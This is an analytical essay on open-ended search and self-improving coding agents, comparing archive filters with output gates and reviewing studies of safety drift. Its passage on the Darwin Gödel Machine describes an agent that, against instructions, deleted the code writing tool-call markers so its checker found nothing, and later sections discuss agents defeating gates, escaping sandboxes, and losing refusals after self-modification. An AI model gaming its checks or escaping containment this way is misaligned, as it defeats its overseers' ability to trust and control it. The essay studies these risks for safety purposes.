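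Minimal criterion coevolution keeps a maze only if a current agent can solve it. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) considers a new task slightly harder than one the population has already solved, which no current agent can do but one could learn to do with some practice. Minimal criterion coevolution deletes this task at once, even though it would push the agents to improve, so difficulty can rise only by drift.

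Their own algorithm, POET, accepts new problems within a range of difficulty instead of asking whether anyone can solve them today. It works on obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. Each course has its own walker, controlled by a neural network that keeps training on that course. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls, and a course counts as solved if the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points. POET starts with flat ground. Whenever a course's walker reaches 200, POET may copy the course with random changes, such as wider gaps or higher stumps, and test the same walker on the copy. It keeps the new course only if the walker scores between 50 and 300, because a lower score means the course is too hard to learn from and a higher one means it is too easy to teach anything. Among the courses that pass, POET prefers the most novel. It also occasionally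 tests each walker on the other courses and lets it replace any walker it outperforms.

To check whether ordinary training could match POET's results, Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had generated and solved. They used the same optimiser and trained five times per course, for up to 16,000 steps. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rugged ground and 13.6 among high stumps. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

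In a fairer comparison, walkers trained on a curriculum that began on flat ground and grew harder in small steps toward the target course, with as much computation as POET had used to get there. These walkers often managed the easiest of three levels of difficult courses but fell well short on the two harder levels. Three further runs of POET without exchanging walkers between courses solved no courses at the hardest level.

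These results are strong evidence for exploring many paths at once and transferring skills between them. They are much weaker evidence for the difficulty band, since none of the comparisons removes only the band. The band is meant to avoid wasting computation on courses that are too hard or too easy. It plausibly does, but the experiments don't measure how much computation it saves.

AC/DC, a system for language models, does include such a test. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes how it evolves a population of models alongside a population of tasks. It creates new models by merging the weights of existing ones and slightly perturbing the result, while a larger language model writes the tasks. Two filters serve as minimal criteria. The first, a gibberish filter, discards a new model if another language model judges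 its answers to three random tasks incoherent. The second replaces any task that no model could solve with that task's parent.

Dai and colleagues measure the population by coverage, the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a selected team answers correctly. Switching off the gibberish filter lowered coverage by 2.46% for teams of three and by 1.18% for teams of eight. For teams of three, that was the largest loss from removing any single component. For teams of eight, it was about the same as the loss from removing the most useful minor component. The numbers are noisy enough to call for caution, since removing all the evolutionary components together lowered coverage for teams of three by 2.36%, slightly less than removing the filter alone. The filter probably helps by a modest amount.

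Filtering still left many novel tasks. Three expert reviewers rated 69% of a sample of AC/DC's filtered tasks as unlike those in standard benchmarks and 38% as creative, compared with 10% and 6% for tasks taken from the benchmarks. Without a sample of unfiltered tasks, however, we can't tell what the filters removed. Dai and colleagues list choosing the right minimal criteria as an open problem.

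In these systems, the search can propose a rejected course again once the walkers have improved, and the band will then admit it. Such a filter delays artifacts until the population can use them, so it is much less likely than a fixed rule to block a discovery permanently.

### More novelty without a filter

An experiment with simulated houses gave less favourable results. In *Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (2020), Charity, Rajesh and colleagues, including Soros, evolved furnished rooms for a simulated resident modelled on the computer game The Sims. The search chooses from 70 pieces of furniture and arranges them in a small room. The resident then lives there for 100 time steps and uses the furniture to satisfy six needs, including hunger, energy and hygiene. It dies if hunger or energy runs out. A room's fitness ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0 if the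 resident dies.

The researchers compared plain novelty search with two versions that added a minimal criterion, one requiring a fitness of 0.1 and the other 0.2. They ran each version 20 times, with 100,000 rooms per run.

| Search | Novel rooms found | Average fitness of the population | Average best fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty only | 181 | 0.033 | 0.56 |
| Novelty, fitness at least 0.1 | 63 | 0.139 | 0.57 |
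| Novelty, fitness at least 0.2 | 62 | 0.162 | 0.57 |

Novelty search without a criterion found almost three times as many different rooms, and its best room was about as good as the others'. But its rooms were worse on average, with a mean fitness of 0.033, which suggests that the resident died in most of them.

Charity and colleagues see the fall in average fitness as a reason to use minimal criteria when the goal is a whole collection of usable designs. Whether they are right depends on the share of the 181 rooms that a resident could survive in, which they don't report. If all the rooms from the filtered runs were habitable, the criterion increased the number of habitable rooms only if fewer than about a third of the 181 were habitable. Otherwise, the search lost viable designs as well as bad ones.

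The result also limits the claim that open-ended search always needs a criterion. Without one, Chromaria stalled, but the search for houses kept finding new rooms. One likely reason is that novelty search rewards difference directly, whereas only the criterion held Chromaria's creatures to any standard. The room was also small and its furniture limited, so the search had no large empty space to get lost in. A criterion seems to matter most when the space is vast and mostly empty and no other pressure keeps the population competent.

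### What a safety filter would reject

All these filters test whether an artifact is viable. A robot outside the maze, a model that writes gibberish and a room that kills its occupant are poor starting points for anything better, so discarding them saves computation and usually loses little of value. A safety filter rejects artifacts because they are dangerous, even if they are viable. Suppose a search for useful programs bars any program that copies itself to other machines. The barred program works, it may be unusually capable, and many later programs might have built on it. In the notation of the pessimistic argument, a viability filter forbids a set $F$ that leads to few valuable artifacts, so $L(F)$, the permitted artifacts lost along with it, stays small. $L(F)$ may not be small when people choose $F$ because it is dangerous.

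This is the main objection to using the evidence for minimal criteria as evidence for safety rules, and it is largely right. But the line between the two kinds of filter is less sharp than it looks. Minimal criterion coevolution rejects fertile tasks to keep tasks solvable. Chromaria's colour rule barely tests viability, since a Chromarian that walks, sees and plants well still fails if it plants on ground of the wrong colour. Because the rule restricts working creatures, it is the closest thing in these experiments to a safety filter. It removed about a sixth of the colour bins at 87.5% and about three quarters at 95%. Evolution carried on well at the looser 87.5% setting because planted bodies kept opening new places to plant.

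POET's results hint that open-ended search can stay productive under constraints, but also that losing one task can hurt progress on another. In some runs, Wang and colleagues allowed only one kind of obstacle, which ruled out most possible courses. Those runs still produced gaps, slopes and stumps that defeated direct training, so a search can evidently lose whole categories of task and remain productive in the rest. But in another case, progress on one course depended on a different one. A walker on flat ground had settled into a crouching shuffle. POET copied the course, added small stumps, and trained a copy of the walker on it, which learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, this upright walker replaced the crouching one on the flat course, where it went on to score 349. When the researchers turned off transfers between courses and trained the crouching walker alone for 3,000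 iterations, it kept crouching and reached only 309.

Wang, Stanley and Clune (2019) conclude in *POET* that the best curriculum is often counterintuitive or even backwards, with a harder task improving the solution to an easier one. If a rule had banned stumps, the walker on flat ground could not have learned to stand the way it did. Nobody tested whether it could have learned the same thing from gaps.

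Safety filters also have to predict harm, whereas viability filters can usually test viability directly. POET finds out whether a walker can cross a course by letting it try, which takes little time or compute. Nobody can test in the same way whether an artifact would do harm in the outside world, so a safety filter will wrongly accept and wrongly reject more artifacts. Search also adapts to its constraints, as it did when Chromarians became better at planting. Under a safety check, it will favour whatever passes, including artifacts that are harmful in ways the check misses.

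So there is fairly good evidence that some test of competence helps open-ended search, at least in large spaces where little else holds the population together. There is almost no evidence on safety filters, because none of these experiments banned artifacts for being dangerous or tested a stand-in for such a ban. A stand-in would not be hard to build. In Chromaria, for example, researchers could ban one colour from every body, leave the other rules unchanged, and count the permitted colours that never appear because the creatures that would have led to them needed to plant on the banned colour.

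## The case for free search behind a controlled boundary

Banning a colour in Chromaria would also stop the population from reaching any permitted colour that can evolve only through creatures of the banned colour. The population could still reach those colours if the banned creatures were allowed to live and reproduce as before but never leave Chromaria. Free search behind a boundary applies the same idea to any open-ended system. The search can generate, test and keep anything inside a sandbox, and the designers check only what comes out.

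A dangerous artifact does its harm outside the search, but its value as a stepping stone lies in what it leads to inside. If designers can control the outside effects without changing the archive, they get safety without losing discoveries. The teams that built the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, Hyperagents, take roughly this approach.

### Filtering the archive or the exit

Suppose a search starts from artifact A and can reach a valuable artifact E through B, C and D. Each of the four steps takes 100 trials on average, because about one alteration in a hundred produces the next artifact. E is harmless, but C is unsafe to release.

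| Rule | Route to E | Average trials to reach E |
|---|---|---|
| Output gate | A–B–C–D–E | 400 |
| Archive filter, no other route | None | Never reached |
| Archive filter, five-step detour | A–F–G–H–I–E | 500 |

Under the output gate, C stays in the archive and the search keeps altering it until D appears. The archive filter discards C as soon as the search finds it. Because D can arise only from an altered C, D and E never appear under this filter. With a detour, the search can reach E, but it needs a quarter more trials.

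These figures assume that every trial goes to the newest artifact on the route. In a real search, nobody knows in advance which artifact leads to the next step, so the search spreads its trials over the archive. If it picks parents at random from an archive that holds only the route so far, the first step takes 100 trials, the second 200 (half of them wasted on A), the third 300 and the fourth 400. The total is 1,000 trials, compared with 1,500 for the five-step detour, so the detour now takes 50% more.

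The output gate has this advantage only if the danger disappears between C and E. Suppose C is a program that copies itself to any machine it can reach, and E is an installer that copies itself only where the owner has agreed. The gate can release E unless E still contains C's copying routine and somebody could easily switch off the permission check. In that case the gate should block E too, and the search has used 400 trials to produce something nobody can use.

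### The Darwin Gödel Machine as a working case

The Darwin Gödel Machine generated 80 agents in its run on SWE-bench, and about 41 passed the test for entry to its archive. The test filters for viability, but nothing in the loop rejects an agent for being dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with versions that each lacked one part. Besides SWE-bench, they used Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several programming languages.

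| Version | Which agent it modifies | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | Any archived agent, with a preference for high scores and few offspring | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | Always the best scorer so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed modifier | Archived agents, but the starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | Always the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

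Removing the archive lowered scores the most, and on Polyglot that version finished with the same score it started with. The greedy version is the closest to a strict quality filter, since it ignores every agent except the current best. It scored about ten points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and eight points lower on Polyglot. The Polyglot gap is probably real, because three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues report no repeats of it. On the complete Polyglot benchmark, the full system's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

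These comparisons are good evidence for keeping weak agents. They don't measure how much a safety filter would hinder the search, because no version left out only the dangerous agents.

Zhang and colleagues relied mostly on a sandbox for safety, but the search needed openings in it. The starting agent had no internet access through its command line, but it could install software from a copy of common package libraries, and it used a language model through a company's servers. The team planned to publish the code without any component that grants elevated access to a system. They found no sign of harmful behaviour in the agents, which is reassuring but weak evidence, since they rewarded the agents only for solving coding tasks.

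An evolved agent can also be more capable outside the boundary than it was during the search. The best agent from the SWE-bench run evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its language model. When the team switched it to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0% with the same new model. An output gate that tests an agent only with the model it evolved with may therefore underestimate its capabilities.

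### When the search learns to pass the check

A side experiment shows how a check can go wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result as ordinary text, without running the tool. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to evolve agents that would not do this. The system inserted special markers whenever a tool ran, and a checker treated any of those markers in the model's own text as a sign of a fake tool call.

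After 150 rounds, one agent had reached 1.67 out of 2 by honest means, such as detecting and deleting invented tool calls. Another scored 2.0 after only two changes in its line of descent. Against instructions, it had removed the code that wrote the markers, so the checker had nothing to find. The team had hidden the checker's code from the agents, and reports that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

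The same thing can happen at the exit if the gate's verdicts influence which agents reproduce. The search will then breed agents that pass the gate, some of them by defeating it. Designers can avoid this by keeping the verdicts out of the search, but then nothing steers the search toward safer artifacts, and the gate may have to reject most of what arrives. AIDE², another self-improving system, goes partway by using a hidden evaluation to determine which of its self-modifications to keep, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). Hiding the test makes cheating harder, but the incentive remains because the verdicts still determine which changes survive.

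### The successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine had a fixed, hand-written step that told each agent what to improve next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the part that does the task and the part that modifies the agent into one program, and the agent can edit all of it. The paper reports medians over five runs of each version. On predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, the score rose from 0 to 0.710, though the starting agent scored 0 because it answered in the wrong format. On designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. Without the archive of earlier agents, the medians on these two tasks were 0 and 0.116. On the Polyglot coding benchmark, Hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

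The modifying part also worked in a field where it had not evolved. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took the version evolved on the paper and robot tasks and gave it 50 rounds to build agents that grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The agents reached a median score of 0.630, compared with 0 when the team started from the original modifying part. The skill of improving agents can therefore carry over to subjects that the designers never tested, so confining a search to a harmless subject, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's team did with coding, is a weaker protection than it seems.

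*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine's clade measure, which pools an agent's test results with those of all its descendants. Suppose an agent passed 2 of its 10 tests, but its descendants passed 30 of their 50. The method would estimate the agent's success rate at (1 + 2)/(2 + 10), or 25%, from its own results, but at (1 + 32)/(2 + 60), or 53%, from the pooled results. The system draws a random value around the pooled estimate when it decides which agent to modify next. Under an output gate, this rule would repeatedly send the search back to a dangerous ancestor if its descendants did well.

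Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a further use for the archive in *Mendel Gödel Machine*. Earlier systems based each change on one agent's failure at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also compare an agent's attempts at several tasks to find a recurring fault, or compare two agents from different lineages on the same task and adapt what the better one did. With the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, this raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* lists 78.3% for this system and 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on the same 60 SWE-bench tasks, but the two used different language models, so the difference is weak evidence about the search methods.

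In the Mendel Gödel Machine, an agent can contribute to another line without having offspring there, because the search uses the record of what the agent did. That suggests a compromise between the two kinds of filter. Designers could bar C from reproducing but keep its record, which the search might use to reach D by altering B. Nobody has tested this, and an agent that studies C's record may rebuild C.

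Successor systems also let the search edit more of its own machinery. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the evaluators evolve along with the agents they score, and the objective changes only at set intervals. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the evaluation and the choice of parents fixed in their main experiments, partly for safety, but let agents try to improve how parents were chosen in a preliminary one. Free search behind a boundary requires a container and an exit check that the search cannot edit.

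An output gate checks a system between search and use, so it cannot protect against one that keeps evolving after release. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a software problem, leaving no moment at which anyone could check the new version before it is used.

### What a sandbox can establish

Researchers use the word "sandbox" for several kinds of environment. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) distinguishes eight kinds by what each can and cannot establish on its own, and the table lists five of them.

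| Environment | What it can establish | What it cannot establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: fixed tasks and scoring | How systems compare on one narrow property | Safety in use, or behaviour outside the test |
| Simulator: a modelled world | How a system behaves in repeatable, low-risk trials | That the results hold in the real world |
| Cyber range: a contained network for practice attacks | How attacks and defences unfold under observation | Physical safety |
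| Digital twin: a virtual copy linked to a real machine | How the machine is running, and what a change might do | Safety in use; the link can also expose the machine to attack |
| Regulatory sandbox: a supervised legal trial | What regulators and firms learned and documented | That the technology works as claimed |

Singh and colleagues reserve the term "AI sandbox" for a bounded experiment that combines isolation, monitoring, a way to intervene and a record of the evidence. They also require a statement of residual risk, meaning whatever the experiment did not cover. In one of their examples, a warehouse robot grips a real load in a guarded area while the rest of the warehouse is simulated. A safety relay stops the robot if it presses too hard. The force measurements can support a claim about how the robot handles the load, but human contact remains a residual risk because no person was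 in the experiment.

Singh and colleagues add a weakest-link rule that a claim about releasing a system can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. Under this rule, the evidence from the Darwin Gödel Machine supports a fairly strong claim that people could trace what the agents changed, but only a weak claim that an evolved agent is safe to use, because all the tests measured coding. Better isolation would not strengthen the second claim. Singh and colleagues also warn that a system under test may corrupt the evidence, and the agent that deleted the markers is a small example.

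The gap between simulation and reality matters for any search that evolves robots or other physical agents. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a simple way to study it with two simulators of different accuracy. Researchers would run the search in the less accurate one, then test its products in the other, which would stand in for the real world. With POET, they might only need to change some physical constants of the obstacle courses and see which walkers still cope. This could serve as a trial run for an output gate by showing how many artifacts that pass inside the sandbox fail outside it.

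### Trials that do harm in themselves

An output gate acts after the trial, which is too late if the trial itself does the damage. Running a bad coding agent in a container wastes some computing time. Running a bad controller on a real robot can break the robot, and testing a drug candidate or a persuasive message on people exposes them to it. In such cases the search must either leave the sandbox or rely on a simulation that may be wrong. Besides their wall-avoidance benchmark, Ecoffet and colleagues propose one in which a search must find good solutions in many categories without ever finding one in the categories its designers have forbidden. A separate literature on safe exploration covers whether a learner can improve while avoiding harmful trials.

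A designer can also block dangerous actions one at a time while the search runs. Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Agent Cohorts for Safe Open-Ended Exploration with Runtime Constraint Memory*, tried this in a small simulation. One agent proposes unusual actions, a second blocks unsafe ones before they run, and a third brings in ideas from distant fields. The system turns failures into short rules that later groups of agents inherit. In 20 runs, no unsafe action ran, and the group reached remote targets that agents debating one another did not. With the inherited rules, the average number of unsafe proposals fell from 10.2 in the first generation to 1.1 in the second.

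This limits trials, so it belongs with the search constraints rather than the output gates. The system drops a low-risk rule after 100 safe trials in a parallel sandbox, but it needs a person's approval to drop a high-risk one. The evidence is thin because a single author ran the simulation and decided in advance which actions counted as unsafe. A real search would have to detect dangers that nobody had listed.

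### Artifacts that are dangerous as information

Some artifacts are dangerous even if they are never released, because knowing about them is enough. If C is a recipe for a weapon, an output gate still leaves it in the archive, where staff can read it and intruders can steal it. Scientists reviewing D and E may also need C's record to understand them.

The usual practice of publishing everything makes this worse. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues log every prompt, code change and failure and release the logs so that others can audit them. That is sensible for agents that review papers. In a search that passes through weapon designs, publishing the logs would release C itself, and keeping them secret would stop outsiders from checking the team's safety claims. Ecoffet and colleagues point to biodefence researchers, who have long had to balance secrecy against telling communities what they need to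 know to stay safe, and to the information security community's responsible disclosure of software flaws.

An archive filter would help only somewhat, because the search has to generate C before the filter can reject it. The filter could still delete the recipe immediately and keep variations on it from accumulating in the archive. To prevent the search from generating the recipe at all, designers would have to exclude the region of the search space that contains it, and they would lose anything the search could reach only through that region.

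### When the boundary fails

Isolation can fail. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that AI agents under test had broken into outside organisations' systems. An open-ended search with an archive depends on the same kind of isolation and may run far more trials, although neither case involved such a search.

The number of trials matters because small risks add up. If each trial has a chance $p$ of getting out, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ trials does so is

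$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

In the lineage from A to E, the search under an output gate tests about 100 altered versions of C before it finds D. If each version has a 0.1% chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape is about 9.5%. Under an archive filter, the search runs C once each time it finds it, with a 0.1% chance of escape each time. The output gate lets the search explore C's descendants, which keeps E reachable but also increases the risk of escape.

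Real trials are not independent, and selection can raise the chance of escape as the search goes on. An agent that finds a way to reach outside the boundary may score better, for instance by looking up answers, and its offspring inherit the method. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that safeguards such as sandboxing "may become increasingly strained or infeasible" as self-improving systems grow more capable.

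One response is to let the boundary depend on the artifact. A search could move C and its descendants to a stricter sandbox, without a network connection or access to shared files, and keep altering them there. D would still appear, but more slowly if the stricter sandbox can run only a few trials at a time. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not do this as built, because its agents needed a company's servers for every step of reasoning. To do this, the team would have to run a language model inside the sandbox.

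## The case that safety, speed and novelty must be traded

Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system cannot maximise safety, speed and novelty together. They conclude that whoever runs one must cap at least one of the three, and should choose openly which one, according to the application. For example, moving a dangerous artifact and its descendants into a stricter sandbox keeps them available to the search but slows it down. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first version of the argument, and the 2026 conference version extends it to agents that modify themselves.

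Those who argue for this trade-off define speed as the rate at which the system generates artifacts, novelty as how original each artifact is, and safety as how well the system keeps to preset constraints so that its products do no harm. In drug discovery, they would put safety first and accept slower, less adventurous exploration. In games and art, where mistakes do little harm, they would prioritize novelty. A driverless car needs quick and reliable responses, so they would give novelty lower priority.

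### Approvals that expire

Engineers often call a system safe if it does not deviate from its intended behaviour. Sheth and colleagues reject this definition for open-ended systems, because nobody can list in advance the errors of a system whose products nobody specified. They define safety instead as the ability to keep identifying, assessing and reducing risks while the system runs. The estimated risk of an artifact $a$ at time $t$ is then the expected harm, given what the observer knows at that time, $M_t$:

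$$\hat R_t(a)=\mathbb{E}[\text{harm}(a)\mid M_t].$$

Suppose a search for cleaning solvents accepts any artifact whose estimated expected harm is below 2 on some agreed scale. On day 10 it finds a solvent that reviewers rate at 1 and approve. On day 40 they rate one of its descendants at 3 and reject it. On day 60 the search finds another product that gives off a poisonous gas when mixed with the first solvent. The estimate for the first solvent now rises to 4, although the solvent itself has not changed. Reviewers therefore have to check each new artifact and also recheck the archive, which keeps growing.

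Sheth and colleagues connect this to Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. They assume that if the observer predicts an artifact badly, it considered that artifact improbable, which holds for cross-entropy, the usual measure of a language model's error. The novelty condition then guarantees that there will always be a later artifact that the present observer considers even less probable. Directed search gives the observer more information for prediction, since a trained agent tends toward whatever earns a high reward, and the designer wrote the reward.

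An improbable artifact isn't necessarily dangerous, though, and an observer can often limit the harm without predicting the artifact. Even if nobody can guess which program a search will write next, no program can send email from a machine without a network connection. The learnability condition also helps the observer, so it is worth continuing to update the assessment, but this takes time because the observer has to study each new artifact.

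A rule fixed at the start reflects a judgment that nobody updates. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which an agent wrote itself a tool to remove a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer records. When the agent later used the tool on medical records, it left in the patients' ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify someone. The list had been reasonable for customer records, and the tool kept running without an error when the data changed.

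### Budgets, rules and overseers

Sheth and colleagues propose several controls that could change along with the system. One is a complexity budget, a cap on how complex artifacts may become, which the operator adjusts during the run so that people can still understand what they are checking. The budget mainly gives people more time. It doesn't measure danger, since a three-line script can wipe a disk and a complicated program can be harmless.

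They also want some rules that the system must never break. They accept that no list covers every unsafe behaviour, and suggest writing some rules as general principles that a language model interprets in each new situation, or letting an AI system revise the rules. The overseer could be layered, with a lightweight monitor checking every artifact and passing doubtful ones to a more resource-intensive reviewer. For artifacts too complex for people to judge, they suggest methods such as debate, in which one AI system has to defend its actions against another.

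Their most ambitious idea is to make the overseer open-ended, so that it evolves alongside the search and learns to judge new kinds of artifact. A related search would deliberately generate harmful artifacts to show where the main search might be heading. Operators could then stop the main search if it came too close to one.

These are research directions, and Sheth and colleagues test none of them. If the overseer evolves, someone must check that its standards don't drift too. If the overseer's verdicts decide which artifacts survive, the search will also learn to exploit it, as one Darwin Gödel Machine agent did when it deleted the markers its checker relied on. A search for harmful artifacts would also fill its archive with the things a safety team least wants to store.

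### Their answers to objections

The 2025 version lists several objections and answers most of them elsewhere in the text. One objection is that safety work will stifle innovation. Sheth and colleagues reply that a rule excludes part of the search space but leaves the system free to explore the rest, so it remains open-ended. They also admit that putting safety first may slow progress, and they accept this. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's short summary of the work, *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, also acknowledges that constraining a system too tightly may limit the creativity that makes it valuable.

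The reply about the remaining space is incomplete because some of that space, the set $L(F)$ from the pessimistic argument, may be reachable only through the forbidden part. The system would then still be open-ended by the formal definition, but it could have lost the discoveries people wanted.

Another objection is that present systems are too weak to do much harm, so safety work can wait. Sheth and colleagues answer that designers should build safety in from the beginning. The conference version calls for examining the risks before large-scale deployment. If the controls take years to develop, this is a good argument even if present systems aren't dangerous.

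The last objection is that open-ended systems cannot be controlled at all, which would make safety measures futile. But if safety means managing risk, it does not require predicting or controlling everything, and a rule that prevents some failures is worth having even if it misses others.

### Whether the trade-off is derived

Sheth and colleagues present the three-way trade-off as an "Impossible Triangle" and illustrate it with applications, but they don't derive it. The applications show that people want different things from a drug search and a game, but not that no system could offer safety, speed and novelty together. They also use "safety" in two senses. One is keeping to constraints set beforehand, which a computer can sometimes check in a fraction of a second, with little loss of speed. The other is assessing the risk of things nobody has seen before, which takes effort, so a trade-off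 does follow.

Say the search produces $r$ artifacts a day, and checking one of novelty $n$ to a safety standard $s$ takes $c(n,s)$ hours. If people and machines together can supply $C$ hours of checking a day, then

$$r\cdot c(n,s)\le C.$$

If checking takes longer when artifacts are more novel or the safety standard is stricter, then a search that already uses all its checking time can increase its safety, speed or novelty only by reducing one of the other two. With 100 hours of checking time a day and one hour per artifact, it can produce 100 artifacts a day. If more novel artifacts take two hours each, it has to slow down to 50 a day to keep the same safety standard.

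Under the inequality, the operator can still avoid the trade by adding checking capacity, finding a faster check, or imposing a constraint that removes waste. Suppose 60 of the 100 daily artifacts are broken, and the operator can discard them with a test that takes almost no time before anyone examines them. The search used to deliver 40 working artifacts a day with an hour's checking each. With the same 100 hours of checking, it can now deliver 50 with two hours each, so speed and safety both improve, and novelty need not fall.

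Earlier experiments suggest that constraints can improve open-ended search. Chromaria's runs with no minimal criterion stagnated, and AC/DC's gibberish filter modestly widened the range of questions its models could collectively answer. In the furnished-room search, however, the filter raised average quality but cut the number of different rooms to about a third. Sheth and colleagues are probably right that safety, speed and novelty must be traded once a search has removed its waste. Nobody has measured how far existing systems are from that point, and until they reach it, some constraints will require no trade-off.

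### Safety drift in agents that change themselves

Several groups have measured how safety changes over time in agents that rewrite their own memory, tools or instructions. Most of these agents pursue a clear measure of success, so they are closer to directed search than to open-ended search. But they store their changes and build on them, as open-ended systems do.

Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that solves software problems and saves strategies from them for later use. After three rounds of ordinary problems, it refused far fewer requests for harmful code. They also tested AFlow, a program that improves the sequence of steps a group of language models follows. The table gives the results, including those after the researchers added a short safety instruction.

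| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

SE-Agent was instructed to treat its memories as references, not rules. The instruction restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals in both systems.

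AFlow's improved workflow drafted three solutions and picked one. When asked for malicious software, it tended to pick the most complete draft, which was also the most harmful. A reviewer reading the workflow would not have found a dangerous step.

Whether repeated checks catch drift early depends on when it happens. When Shao and colleagues trained models on tasks the models had set themselves, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. A simulated customer-service agent behaved well until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to link refunds with good ratings. Someone checking every 50 rounds would have found the problem only at round 100.

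*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports another case, SEAgent (not to be confused with SE-Agent), which operates a computer through its screen. After SEAgent trained itself, its rate of unsafe completions on a safety benchmark rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, looked for the cause. They let agents built on seven language models collect experience from harmless tasks only and left the models' weights untouched. They then gave the agents harmful requests and measured how often they complied. A longer prompt might by itself make a model less careful, so on five of the models they also replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. These are the results for harmful tasks in a web browser:

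| Model | Before | With experience from harmless tasks | Same length, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The control rules out prompt length as the main cause. Zhao and colleagues argue that the stored experience pushes the agent to act because it describes how to finish tasks but never when to stop. Giving the agent more of these harmless records at a time made it less safe. No model's safety returned to its starting level, and it was still declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

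When the agents could also store their own refusals, they complied with fewer harmful requests but began to refuse harmless ones. This trade between safety and usefulness is the closest result in these studies to what Sheth and colleagues describe.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared each self-modifying agent with a twin that could not change itself. The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to 89 files of email, calendars, finances and other records. In each of 48 sequences, an agent first did ordinary tasks and updated its instructions, memory or tools. Das and colleagues then froze it and gave it tasks in which its new habits might do harm, such as by passing on private information the recipient didn't need. With one exception, the self-modified agents completed more of these tasks than their twins, whichever model they used and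 whatever they had updated. They also had safety failures that Das and colleagues traced to the earlier updates, while the twins stayed safe.

The researchers revised the tasks to look for cases in which the changed agent failed and its twin did not, so the twins' lack of failures is partly a result of the method. We can infer little from the results about how often such failures happen in ordinary use. But the researchers made sure that an agent could complete every safety task without breaking a rule, so the failures were not necessary for the extra completions, at least within each task. Das and colleagues also found warning signs of unsafe behaviour in the agents' written reasoning, and monitoring that reasoning reduced the failures with few false alarms.

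These measurements show that safety falls when an agent optimises something else and nothing in the loop protects safety. To learn how protecting safety affects speed and novelty, researchers would have to add protections of increasing strength to an open-ended search and measure both, which nobody has done.

### Can an isolated system stay safe?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, arguing that a society of AI agents cannot keep evolving, be completely isolated from human input and stay safe all at once. If so, the drift in the studies above would be inevitable in any system that keeps evolving without human input.

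Their argument treats human safety standards as an ideal distribution $\pi^*$ over everything the agents might write. Let $\Theta_t$ be the state of all the agents at round $t$. In an isolated system, each state depends only on the one before, so no new information about human standards can get in. A standard result of information theory then gives

$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1})\le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t),$$

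where $I$ is the amount of information that the agents' state carries about the standards. Wang and colleagues conclude that this information "inevitably decays". The inequality says only that it cannot grow. A file that a computer copies exactly every night satisfies the inequality and loses nothing.

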